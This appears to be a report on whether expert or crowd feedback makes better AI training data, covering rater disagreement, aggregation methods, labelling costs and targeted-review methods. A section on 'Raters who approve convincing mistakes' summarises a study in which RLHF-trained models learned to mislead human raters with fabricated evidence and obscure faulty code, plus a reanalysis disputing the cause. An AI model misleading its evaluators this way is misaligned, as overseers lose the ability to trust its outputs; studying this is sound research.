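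VERA-MH's clinicians agreed well overall, but when they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The psychiatrists' scores varied most on hallucinations and suicide, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, but the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting. Their answers on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). The poll took place at a presentation of the findings, which may have influenced the answers, but the split still makes it less likely that the first three psychiatrists were unusual.

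### Raters who contradict themselves

Before deciding how to combine conflicting judgements, a developer needs to know whether each rater would give the same judgement again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets of ratings, neither limited to specialists. One rater scored the same exchange three times, giving a "Hello" and the routine greeting in reply 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0.

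Those cases are extreme, but in one of the datasets, raters who saw two requests with the same meaning gave them scores more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Filtering out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also raised the average harm rating, because the more consistent raters tended to see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering produces a better reward model.

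The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so their individual consistency can't be measured. C's scores for boundaries look more like the result of a firm rule than of inconsistent judgement. Having experts rate some items twice, as described earlier for monitoring raters, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Ways to combine conflicting judgements

Majority vote is the simplest method. As the earlier warfarin arithmetic showed, it works well against random errors but not against errors that raters share. VERA-MH used majority vote and turned to the psychologist's rating only when all three raters disagreed, which happened once. The psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 if all three raters had been equally likely to dissent.

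When experts mark answers on a scale, developers usually average the marks. Jafari's team objects that averaging A's 4 with C's 2 gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view. This is a serious problem when a developer has to decide whether an answer is safe enough to release. It matters less when training only compares answers, because adding the same amount to every mark leaves the ranking unchanged. On boundaries, though, C gave almost every answer the same mark, so C's marks hardly affect the ranking. A model trained on the average would mostly learn what the other two psychiatrists wanted and almost nothing of C's rule.

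A majority vote counts all raters equally, even though some are more accurate than others. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together. In outline, it starts from the majority's answers, measures how often each rater departs from them, gives the more accurate raters more weight, and repeats until the estimates settle. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with both verdicts equally likely beforehand. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, less often than the best rater alone. With accuracy-based weights, the best rater outvotes the other two when both disagree with her, and she is right in 80% of those cases.

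Without gold items, however, the method can estimate raters' accuracy only from how well their answers agree. If most raters share an error, as in the warfarin example, it will rate the pharmacist who is right as unreliable. It also assumes that a right answer exists, which is doubtful for C's rule about disclosure.

Adjudication, in which experts discuss their differences or a senior colleague decides, works best when an expert has missed something. If two of three clinicians overlook a veiled reference to suicide, a vote will preserve their mistake, but the third can point it out in discussion. Discussion can also expose an ambiguous instruction, and fixing it improves all later ratings. Jafari's team doubts that discussion would have helped its psychiatrists, since they understood the instructions and disagreed about what a chatbot should do. More discussion might have produced conformity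 instead of better judgement. But 90 minutes of practice is a weak test, and the researchers concede that further calibration might have helped.

If the disagreement is real, a developer can keep every expert's judgement, which preserves information that the other methods discard. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts declare their clinical approach before they start, so that each mark can be traced to an approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to the experts whose approach suits its callers. Wide disagreement can also prompt the system to respond more cautiously or send the conversation to a person. But a general chatbot still has to give one reply, usually without knowing whether the user is curious or in danger. Keeping the disagreement is also useful only if each expert's judgements are stable, and some raters contradict themselves.

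The last option is to put one person in charge. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies. A psychologist, for example, would have the final word on a mental health chatbot. Decisions are quick and consistent, and everyone knows whom to ask for the reasons, but the model also picks up that person's blind spots. The guide suggests that a company that needs five experts to judge one interaction may have made its product too broad, though it accepts that organisations working across cultures may need several people. ChatGPT, with more than a billion weekly users, is a very broad product.

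A developer could combine these methods, using discussion to clear up misunderstandings, a vote to settle the remaining factual questions, and a named person to decide policy. It could also keep the original ratings so that others can examine the result.

### Who chooses the panel

The choice of experts can by itself determine how a chatbot behaves. A chatbot built to expert C's standard would tell users that it is an AI in nearly every sensitive conversation, which may reduce overreliance but put off people who have no other support. One built to expert A's standard would often just suggest professional help, which may keep those people talking but leave them less clear that they are talking to an AI.

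OpenAI chooses its own clinicians and also consults a Council on Well-Being and AI, which it mentions in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Such a panel has access to the company's models and can influence training directly, but it also relies on the company to supply its questions and data and to publish its findings.

Spring Health also has a conflict of interest, since it sells mental health care and VERA-MH's developers hold shares in it. But it has published the code, the conversations and the clinicians' ratings, and it invited comments for several months from researchers, AI developers and people with experience of mental illness, among others. In September 2026, it opened another rubric, on harm from other people, to public comment (Spring Health, 2026). Publishing this material lets outsiders challenge the standard, although the company still decides which comments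 to accept.

More than 30 clinical experts from several organisations, including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped Transluce define and validate the 14 behaviours it tested. Drawing experts from several organisations makes their judgements less likely to reflect one employer's habits, though here too the organisation running the test convened the group. Transluce also published a template of its legal agreements with the AI developers.

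All these panels rely heavily on professionals. Jackman (2026), in *When psychiatry does not learn*, argues that psychiatry's authority can determine whose testimony is believed and which harms are measured, and calls for people with lived experience to have a role in governance. Clinicians have seen many patients and know which signs tend to precede a crisis, but a patient may know better how it feels to confide in a chatbot and get a hotline number back. Jafari's team expects that including patients, carers and community workers would increase disagreement. That is a drawback, but a panel without them looks more united only because it leaves out some of the people affected.

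### When professional norms and users' wishes conflict

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user likes talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, then says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it. A lonely adult might well prefer a companion that never raised the subject, and training only on users' ratings would probably produce one. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could similarly learn to say what patients find comforting at the time instead of what helps them later.

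Professional caution can also do harm. Psychiatrist B described a safe response so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again.

Clinicians' judgement should outweigh users' preferences when a mistake could be irreversible and clinical knowledge bears directly on the risk. For example, a user's wish for information about suicide methods shouldn't override that judgement. Users should have more say over tone, whether they get advice or just a listener, and perhaps how often they are reminded that they are talking to a machine, because a psychiatrist's training gives no special authority over those preferences.

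Many cases fall between the two. Transluce found that recent models will still help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggest that the user may be the subject. Clinicians can describe the warning signs, but it is a value judgement how many novelists a chatbot should turn away to protect one person in danger, and clinicians have no more right than anyone else to make that judgement alone.

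Users can sometimes decide in advance whether someone else should be alerted. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need more support. People can agree while they are well to a notification they might refuse during a crisis, and clinicians can help define when the system should send it.

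## Evidence on whether experts give better training data than crowd workers

A developer might pay a pharmacist instead of a crowd worker because her labels are more accurate, because a model trained on them performs better, or because users prefer that model's answers. Evidence for one of these reasons doesn't establish the others. For example, if crowd workers' mistakes are random, a large number of their labels may train a model as well as a few accurate ones. Even if the pharmacist's labels are good, users may prefer a fluent answer that leaves out a warning about paracetamol.

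A fair test would give experts and crowd workers the same items and instructions, train identical models on each group's labels, and have someone outside both groups grade the results. Published studies usually leave out at least one of these steps, and many measure only label accuracy. The clearest comparisons of trained models, from 2008 and 2026, concern the feelings and opinions in short texts, not medicine or law. The most detailed evidence on what readers prefer concerns literary prose.

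### How accurate the labels are

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is the classic case for using crowd workers. The researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to redo five language tasks that experts had already labelled, with ten workers labelling each item.

In one task, experts and crowd workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions, including anger, fear and joy. A single expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.42 for a single worker's. Averaging four workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.59, about the same as one expert's. The number of workers needed to match an expert ranged from two for anger to nine for surprise, and for fear even ten fell slightly short.

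Crowds also did well on the other tasks. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, a vote of ten workers matched the expert labels 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of items. In a task on the meaning of the word "president", the workers' vote differed from the expert label on one of 177 examples. In that example, the expert label was wrong because it marked a reference to the president of Egypt as meaning the head of a company.

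On tasks that any fluent reader can do, experts have little relevant knowledge that crowd workers lack. Specialist knowledge matters much more on GPQA (2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject answered about 65% of the questions correctly. People with similar training in other fields answered about 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The gap between specialists and outsiders is wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers paid question writers extra when specialists answered correctly and outsiders didn't.

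Combining outsiders' answers would close such a gap only if they rarely made the same mistake. If their wrong answers were split evenly among the other three options, each would get 22% of the votes, and a large enough group would still pick the right answer. But if most outsiders choose the same plausible wrong option, as in the warfarin example, a larger group doesn't help.

Recruiters on crowd platforms also rely on people's claims about themselves. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators judged whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. Native speakers on Prolific who described themselves as experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 69.0% of the time. A local group of students with training in the subject reached 80.8%, although English was not their first language. The study suggests that Prolific's description of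 "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention, so their training may not explain the whole 12-point gap.

### Raters who approve convincing mistakes

A test on a fixed set of answers can overstate how well raters will do later, because training changes the answers they see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues examined this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The raters were 35 experienced readers from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

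After reinforcement learning, raters approved the models' answers more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The raters had become worse at spotting mistakes:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
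| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests raters had time to write. The raters spent as long on the new answers as on the old ones, or slightly longer, so they hadn't become lazier.

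The raters in Wen and colleagues' study were capable people, but a good general education didn't prevent their mistakes. However, the study didn't compare raters of different skill. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the raters may have lacked time more than expertise.

A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on the original explanation of how the models came to mislead people. It reports that the training software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. In those examples, neither the model nor the reward model had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could only make the arguments sound better.

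The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Wen's raters did approve many wrong answers, but it is unclear how often ordinary training would produce such answers.

### Models trained on each group's labels

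Snow and colleagues also trained simple systems to predict emotions from the words in a headline, using 100 headlines for training and 900 for testing. Systems trained on one expert's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 with the other experts' ratings. Systems trained on one crowd label per headline reached 0.14, and those trained on ten reached 0.19. One explanation is that a system trained on one expert's labels learned that expert's consistent biases, while the crowd labels came from several people whose biases partly cancelled out. However, all of these systems were weak and worked very differently from modern language models.

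A newer comparison using modern models finds that whether experts give better training data depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers, students and an expert label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, they marked which aspects of the restaurant a sentence judged, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect. Three crowd workers and three students labelled each sentence, and each group's final label was decided by majority vote.

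The researchers then trained the same models on each set of labels. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds:

| Task and model | Crowd workers' labels | Students' labels | Expert's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier task, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| Harder task, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
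| Harder task, MvP (an older, smaller model) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 64.0 |

The choice of labeller hardly mattered on the easier task. On the harder task, the expert's labels added 6 points with Llama and almost 13 with the older model, so poor labels seem to have hurt the stronger model less.

Expertise doesn't explain all of that difference. The students had little or no labelling experience, yet with Llama their labels closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the crowd workers and the expert. The majority vote may also have hurt both groups. For the students, at least, a label counted only if most raters marked exactly the same words, so three people who agreed about the food but selected slightly different phrases could end up with no label.

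Some of the expert's lead may also come from knowing the conventions of this kind of work. The expert was a doctoral student who had helped produce the original dataset and who reviewed its existing labels instead of starting afresh, leaving 93% of them unchanged. Two other experienced annotators set the correct answers for the test after agreeing on detailed rules about which words belong to a phrase.

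Accounting for each crowd worker's reliability can recover part of the difference. Snow and colleagues gave more weight to workers who did well on a small number of gold items, which raised the accuracy of the combined labels by about 4 points on the sentence task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events. *REALM* (2026) trains a language model to learn the task and each worker's reliability together. On a dataset of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, half of the workers agreed with the trusted labels barely more often than chance. The model still reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for one trained on the trusted labels.

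The method outperformed the other methods on all three datasets where workers' quality varied widely, but made no difference on a fourth, where trained raters were all about equally good. It therefore works by finding the workers who already know the answer, and can't help if none of them do.

### Comparisons between two model answers

Sentiment labels differ from the preference comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. In those comparisons, the wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of rater. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and on another occasion chose the better answer in each pair.

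When the researchers converted the scores into choices, the same person gave the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time. Two different people using the same format agreed 54% of the time when scoring and 59% when choosing. Changing the format therefore altered the verdict nearly as much as changing the person. The items that caused serious disagreement in each format had an overlap of only about 25%.

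The study had no expert group, but it affects how to interpret studies that have one. If physicians score answers one at a time and crowd workers choose between pairs, the difference in their labels may come entirely from the rating method. Instructions can have a similar effect, as NVIDIA suspected when a model trained on its software engineers' comparisons was poor at judging whether code was correct.

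MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), contains judgements from experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair: two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers. They recorded which answer they preferred overall and how strongly, and separately judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

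With this design, researchers could train one reward model on the specialists' choices and another on the crowd workers', then test both on questions with trusted answers. *ResponseRank* aimed instead to learn from the strength of people's preferences. It trained on one of the four judgements, picked at random, and tested against the majority, which treats the two groups as interchangeable. The test also leaves out ties, so it excludes the most informative cases, in which both specialists oppose both crowd workers.

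Disagreement between specialists and crowd workers in MultiPref wouldn't by itself show that the specialists were right, because the better answer to many of its prompts is partly a matter of taste, and having a graduate degree doesn't make someone's preference the correct one.

### Corrected labels on a clinical benchmark

In medicine, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 13.5 percentage points from training on better labels. The study examined MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as the risk of bleeding. The test's creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes and a program to calculate the scores.

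At least 27% of the test's 1,047 answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another the program counted part of a coma score twice. Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer without seeing the old one, using web search and a code-running tool. They kept the new answer if at least four copies agreed, or in some cases if three agreed and another came very close.

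Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the questions, again without seeing either label. The new labels matched their answers 74% of the time and the old labels 20%. The researchers had picked these questions from those where the two labels differed most, so the old labels were much more accurate than 20% overall.

Finally, they trained two copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 questions, one with the old labels and one with the new. Both began at 28% on the physicians' 50 questions. Late in training, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%, 13.5 points higher than the 38.4% averaged by the copy trained on the old ones.

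That difference is about seven questions out of 50. Its published margin of error, from 10.6 to 16.6 points, appears to reflect repeated tests of the same two models, so a new training run or another 50 questions could give a result outside it. On all 887 test questions with reliable new labels, the gain was 8.7 points, but here the new labels were also the answer key, which favoured the model trained on the same kind of labels. On three related medical tests, the gain was about one point.

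The experiment is good evidence that wrong labels damage a model, because the two copies differed only in their labels. But it doesn't compare experts with crowd workers, or even experts with AI, because an older AI system produced one set of training labels and a newer one produced the other. Three physicians established which set to trust by checking a sample of 50 questions instead of thousands.

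### What readers and patients prefer

Experts and ordinary users can prefer opposite things. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared the judgements of 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups chose between an excerpt by a trained writer and one by an AI model, each imitating a well-known author.

When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers chose the AI's excerpt for its writing quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the trained readers chose the AI's excerpt 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

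A reward model trained on the general readers' first judgements would have learned to reward the AI's usual style, whereas one trained on the trained readers' would have learned to penalise it. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 for writing quality compared with 0.08, so each of their choices gave a clearer signal. But they weren't neutral, because they had also written the human excerpts. Although nobody judged their own, they may have favoured work that resembled it.

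*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found no significant difference between expert and lay judges once the AI had been trained on an author's books. But that result is based on majority votes over only 90 comparisons per group. *Readers Prefer Outputs* used 10,920 individual judgements and found that general readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin than experts did. The two results are compatible if the gap between experts and general readers has narrowed but not closed.

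Neither study included a model trained on crowd work, so neither shows that readers prefer a model trained on experts' ratings to one trained on crowd workers' ratings.

In medicine, patients and clinicians often judge different qualities. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that people frequently found AI answers more complete and helpful than physicians', and that patients often appreciated the extra detail. Clinicians in several of the studies checked accuracy and safety instead. They generally found no major harmful errors, but physicians in one study rated a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful.

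### When crowds and users are the better judges

Whether raters should be chosen for their expertise depends on what their ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes the roles raters can play, one of which is to provide evidence about something that is true or false regardless of what they think. It gives the example of a DeepMind project in which raters judged whether a chatbot had broken rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. Someone who knows what counts as financial advice will apply that rule more accurately.

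Patients who take warfarin are the right judges of whether an explanation of it is easy to follow. A pharmacist may find the explanation clear because she already understands the drug. Similarly, people who read summaries on their phones are the right judges of whether a summary is too long to read on one.

Lay people can also recognise some factual errors. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot advice about medical symptoms, participants generally trusted accurate advice and often identified inaccurate advice as wrong. Accuracy affected their trust more than a confident or tentative tone did. Some medical questions may therefore not need a physician. But recognising bad advice about familiar symptoms is easier than noticing that otherwise sensible advice has left out a drug interaction.

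Instructions can matter more than the type of rater. Two of Donhauser's students misunderstood the easier task and marked every aspect that a sentence didn't mention as neutral. Agreement among the students was about 50% in the batches with the most confusion, compared with more than 80% in the others. The researchers then added a warning to the crowd workers' version, and agreement among the crowd workers averaged 79%, compared with 63% for the students.

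Experts also make mistakes, and their credentials can make these harder to notice. The expert's wrong label for the president of Egypt was discovered only because nine of the ten crowd workers voted against it. Ye and colleagues warn that clinicians can miscalculate a score or disagree about an ambiguous case, and that different versions of a guideline can give different answers. A careful physician who relies on an old version may still be wrong. Paying a specialist supplier doesn't remove the problem either. The investment firm Bridgewater received faulty labels from a vendor.

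### Results from companies that sell expert work

Much of the evidence for expert training data comes from companies that sell such data. Surge AI reported the gains from its expert-written business tasks, Scale AI produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Handshake AI developed a method for writing better rubrics. These companies have the experts, the data and the customers' problems, so they can run experiments that a university can't. But they also choose which experiments to run and which results to publish, and they have little reason to publish a test in which crowd workers did as well as experts.

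The choice of baseline matters more than outright errors. Surge AI's study, for example, didn't include a model trained on tasks written by capable generalists. For that comparison, the company would have had to pay for a second dataset it had no plans to sell.

Researchers at Scale AI found that physicians' rubrics did no better in training than rubrics a model had written from a good reference answer. This result deserves more weight because Scale AI sells access to specialists, so the finding goes against its commercial interest.

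## What expert feedback costs, and how to spend it on the right examples

A pharmacist's labels can be more accurate than a crowd worker's but still be a poor purchase if the same money would buy enough crowd labels to make up the difference. That depends on what each label costs and what kind of mistakes the crowd workers make.

### Pay by field

In early December 2026 the median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour, with typical rates between $35 and $150, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which draws on 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms. Those jobs range from transcription to law. For specialist fields, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rate on each platform over the four weeks to 4 December:

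| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Platforms hire in different countries, which probably explains part of the pay gap, but it can't explain all of it. Among law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, another platform. That category is broad enough that it may well include both senior litigators and bookkeepers, which could account for some of the difference.

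News reports tend to quote the top of the range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, mentions up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarises a Financial Times profile of Mercor in which radiologists earned up to $375. Most of Mercor's experts earn much less than that, and the company gives its average contracted rate as $90. It has advertised $100–200 an hour for emergency physicians and $100 for management consultants. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor listing from December, offers $80–90 to design and review tests of AI models on mineral exploration data.

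A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. The Star reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day in total, an average of about $133 each. At $90 an hour, that is about an hour and a half of paid work a day.

### From hourly pay to the price of a label

The developer pays more than the expert earns. According to the research firm Sacra, Mercor pays contractors 60–70% of its gross revenue, and the rest covers its costs and profit. If the same share applied to every contract, an expert earning $90 an hour would cost the developer between $129 and $150. A developer with its own panel avoids this margin but has to recruit and test the experts itself.

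The table below applies these rates to three kinds of work. The time for a comparison comes from CH-Wang's annotators. The three hours for a rubric are an assumption based on the "several hours" each of Katya's tasks took at Mercor. The range for a hard task reflects the falling time targets a retail specialist described to Dzieza. The dollar figures are illustrative, since these people didn't all earn $90 an hour.

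| Work | Time | Expert's pay | Developer's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing two long answers | 7 minutes | $10.50 | $15–17.50 |
| Writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric | 3 hours | $270 | $386–450 |
| Writing a long task that a model will fail | 3.5–8 hours | $315–720 | $450–1,200 |

The rubric costs about 26 times as much as the comparison. But if a model writes 40 answers to the prompt in one training run, the expert's pay comes to less than $7 per answer, and each later run lowers that figure further.

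### How many votes replace an expert

Suppose a crowd worker charges $0.50 to choose between two answers and is right 60% of the time, while an expert earns $100 an hour, spends six minutes on each item and is right 90% of the time. If the crowd workers make their mistakes independently, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time. Matching the expert's 90% takes about 41 votes, which cost $20.50. The expert's label costs $10, or at most $16.70 with Mercor's margin added.

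For a target of 90%, the number of votes needed is roughly

n ≈ 1.64 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

where p is the accuracy of a single vote. The denominator matters most. A worker who is right 55% of the time has half the lead over guessing of one who is right 60% of the time, so the developer needs about four times as many votes.

| Accuracy of one vote | Votes needed for 90% | Cost at $0.50 a vote | Cost at $1.50 a vote |
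| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | about 163 | about $82 | about $245 |
| 60% | 41 | $20.50 | $61.50 |
| 70% | 9 | $4.50 | $13.50 |
| 80% | 5 | $2.50 | $7.50 |

The crowd is therefore the better buy on tasks that most people can do fairly well. But $0.50 a vote is a reasonable price only if workers read quickly. A worker who also spends six minutes on each item would earn $5 an hour. At $15 an hour, each vote would cost $1.50, making the expert cheaper than a crowd that is right 70% of the time.

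### Shared mistakes put a limit on voting

The calculation breaks down when workers make the same mistakes. Suppose they are right 75% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 15% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the worse answer is more fluent and the flaw takes a pharmacist to see. A single vote is still right 60% of the time:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.60

This crowd would score the same as the previous one on a test of average accuracy. But with 41 votes per item, the majority is right on nearly all of the easier items and wrong on nearly all of the items with the hidden flaw. The combined labels are about 75% accurate, and even a thousand votes per item wouldn't improve them. No amount of spending on this crowd would raise accuracy to 90%, while the expert still costs $10.

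Milder overlap between workers' mistakes also wastes money. If the errors of any two workers have a correlation of 0.1, n votes are equivalent to n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent votes, by a standard formula. The 41 votes are then equivalent to about eight, and no number of votes can be equivalent to more than ten.

### Sending experts only the doubtful items

A developer can also combine the two sources through routing. Crowd workers or an AI model label every item, and experts check only those that look doubtful, for example because workers disagreed or the model's prediction had low confidence.

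In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 items, cheap labels cost $0.50 each and 20% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. A flag selects 2,500 items, including 1,600 of the errors, and experts relabel them at $10 each. If the experts are right 95% of the time, they leave 125 errors, and another 400 remain among the unflagged items. The finished dataset has 525 errors, or 5.25%, and costs $30,000 ($5,000 for the cheap labels and $25,000 for the experts).

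Having experts label all 10,000 items would cost $100,000 and leave 5% of the labels wrong. If the developer started with routing, paying experts to label the other 7,500 items would cost another $75,000 and result in 25 fewer errors, or $3,000 per error avoided.

Most of the benefit comes from the flag. The table keeps the budget at $30,000 and the number of selected items at 2,500:

| Share of errors the flag catches | Errors left in the dataset |
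| --- | --- |
| 25% (the same as random selection) | 16.25% |
| 50% | 11.25% |
| 80% | 5.25% |
| 95% | 2.25% |

With a very good flag, routing only the flagged items to experts gives cleaner data than having experts label everything. The same can happen with an ordinary flag if the experts are less accurate. If they are right 90% of the time, having them label everything leaves 10% of labels wrong, while routing leaves 6.5% wrong. The unflagged cheap labels are 94.7% accurate, so experts relabelling them would add more mistakes than they removed.

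### RLTHF

In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to flag labels that were likely to be wrong. GPT-4o first labelled the better answer in every pair, and the researchers trained the reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice above the other answer. When GPT-4o's choice scored much higher, the label fitted the pattern of the other labels and was usually right. When it scored only slightly higher, or lower, people disagreed with GPT-4o much more often.

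The method reverses the lowest-ranked labels because they contradict the pattern so strongly. People label the pairs ranked just above these. The next reward model trains on the human labels and GPT-4o's most trusted labels, and leaves out many of the uncertain pairs in between. It trains on each human label several times so that GPT-4o's far more numerous labels don't outweigh the human ones. The researchers repeated this for up to five rounds on a quarter of the data, then used the last reward model to relabel the whole set.

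They tested the method on two public datasets, HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an AI assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of online posts. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers also trained chatbots on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the same model before preference training. The figures show how often it preferred the newly trained model:

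| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs mattered, since the same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. Five rounds of retraining without new human labels left the reward model almost where it started, at 75.7% on HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues attribute the method's small lead over full human labelling to its filtering out some of the noise in the human labels.

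The saving of 93–94% may not carry over to expert work. Neither dataset requires professional knowledge, and the human labels came from the datasets themselves. The experiment therefore couldn't show how accurate a pharmacist would be after a week of judging only difficult pairs.

### Hybrid Preferences

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues at AI2 trained reward models on many mixtures of human and AI labels, using MultiPref, the dataset with labels from both specialists and crowd workers. They trained a second model to predict how well a given mixture would work, and used it to decide which pairs people should label.

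Reward models trained on the selected mixtures of human and AI labels scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained on human labels alone or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. Finding where human labels help most requires both human and AI labels on thousands of pairs, so the method saves money only if the developer later labels much more similar data.

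### The human-checked core of Skywork-Reward-V2

Human labels can also guide the AI model that labels the rest. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public comparisons, kept 26 million, and had people fully check fewer than 500,000. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the checking over about nine months. Each pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At the team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, nine months would produce only about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, so the fully checked set may be much smaller than 500,000.

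The researchers repeatedly trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it against human labels. For each human-checked pair that the reward model got wrong, a program retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. When the reward model was right, the program retrieved fewer, depending on the model's confidence. Several AI models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, automatic filters processed the millions of remaining pairs.

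The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. In an earlier version of the dataset, training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat that older model, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data barely helped.

In an experiment limited to the first round, filtering the new data with AI models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering it with people raised it by 2.3. A separate test showed that most of the gain from using people came from giving them better information and tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, not much more than the AI models had. Giving them notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1, and the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants,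 raised it to 3.2.

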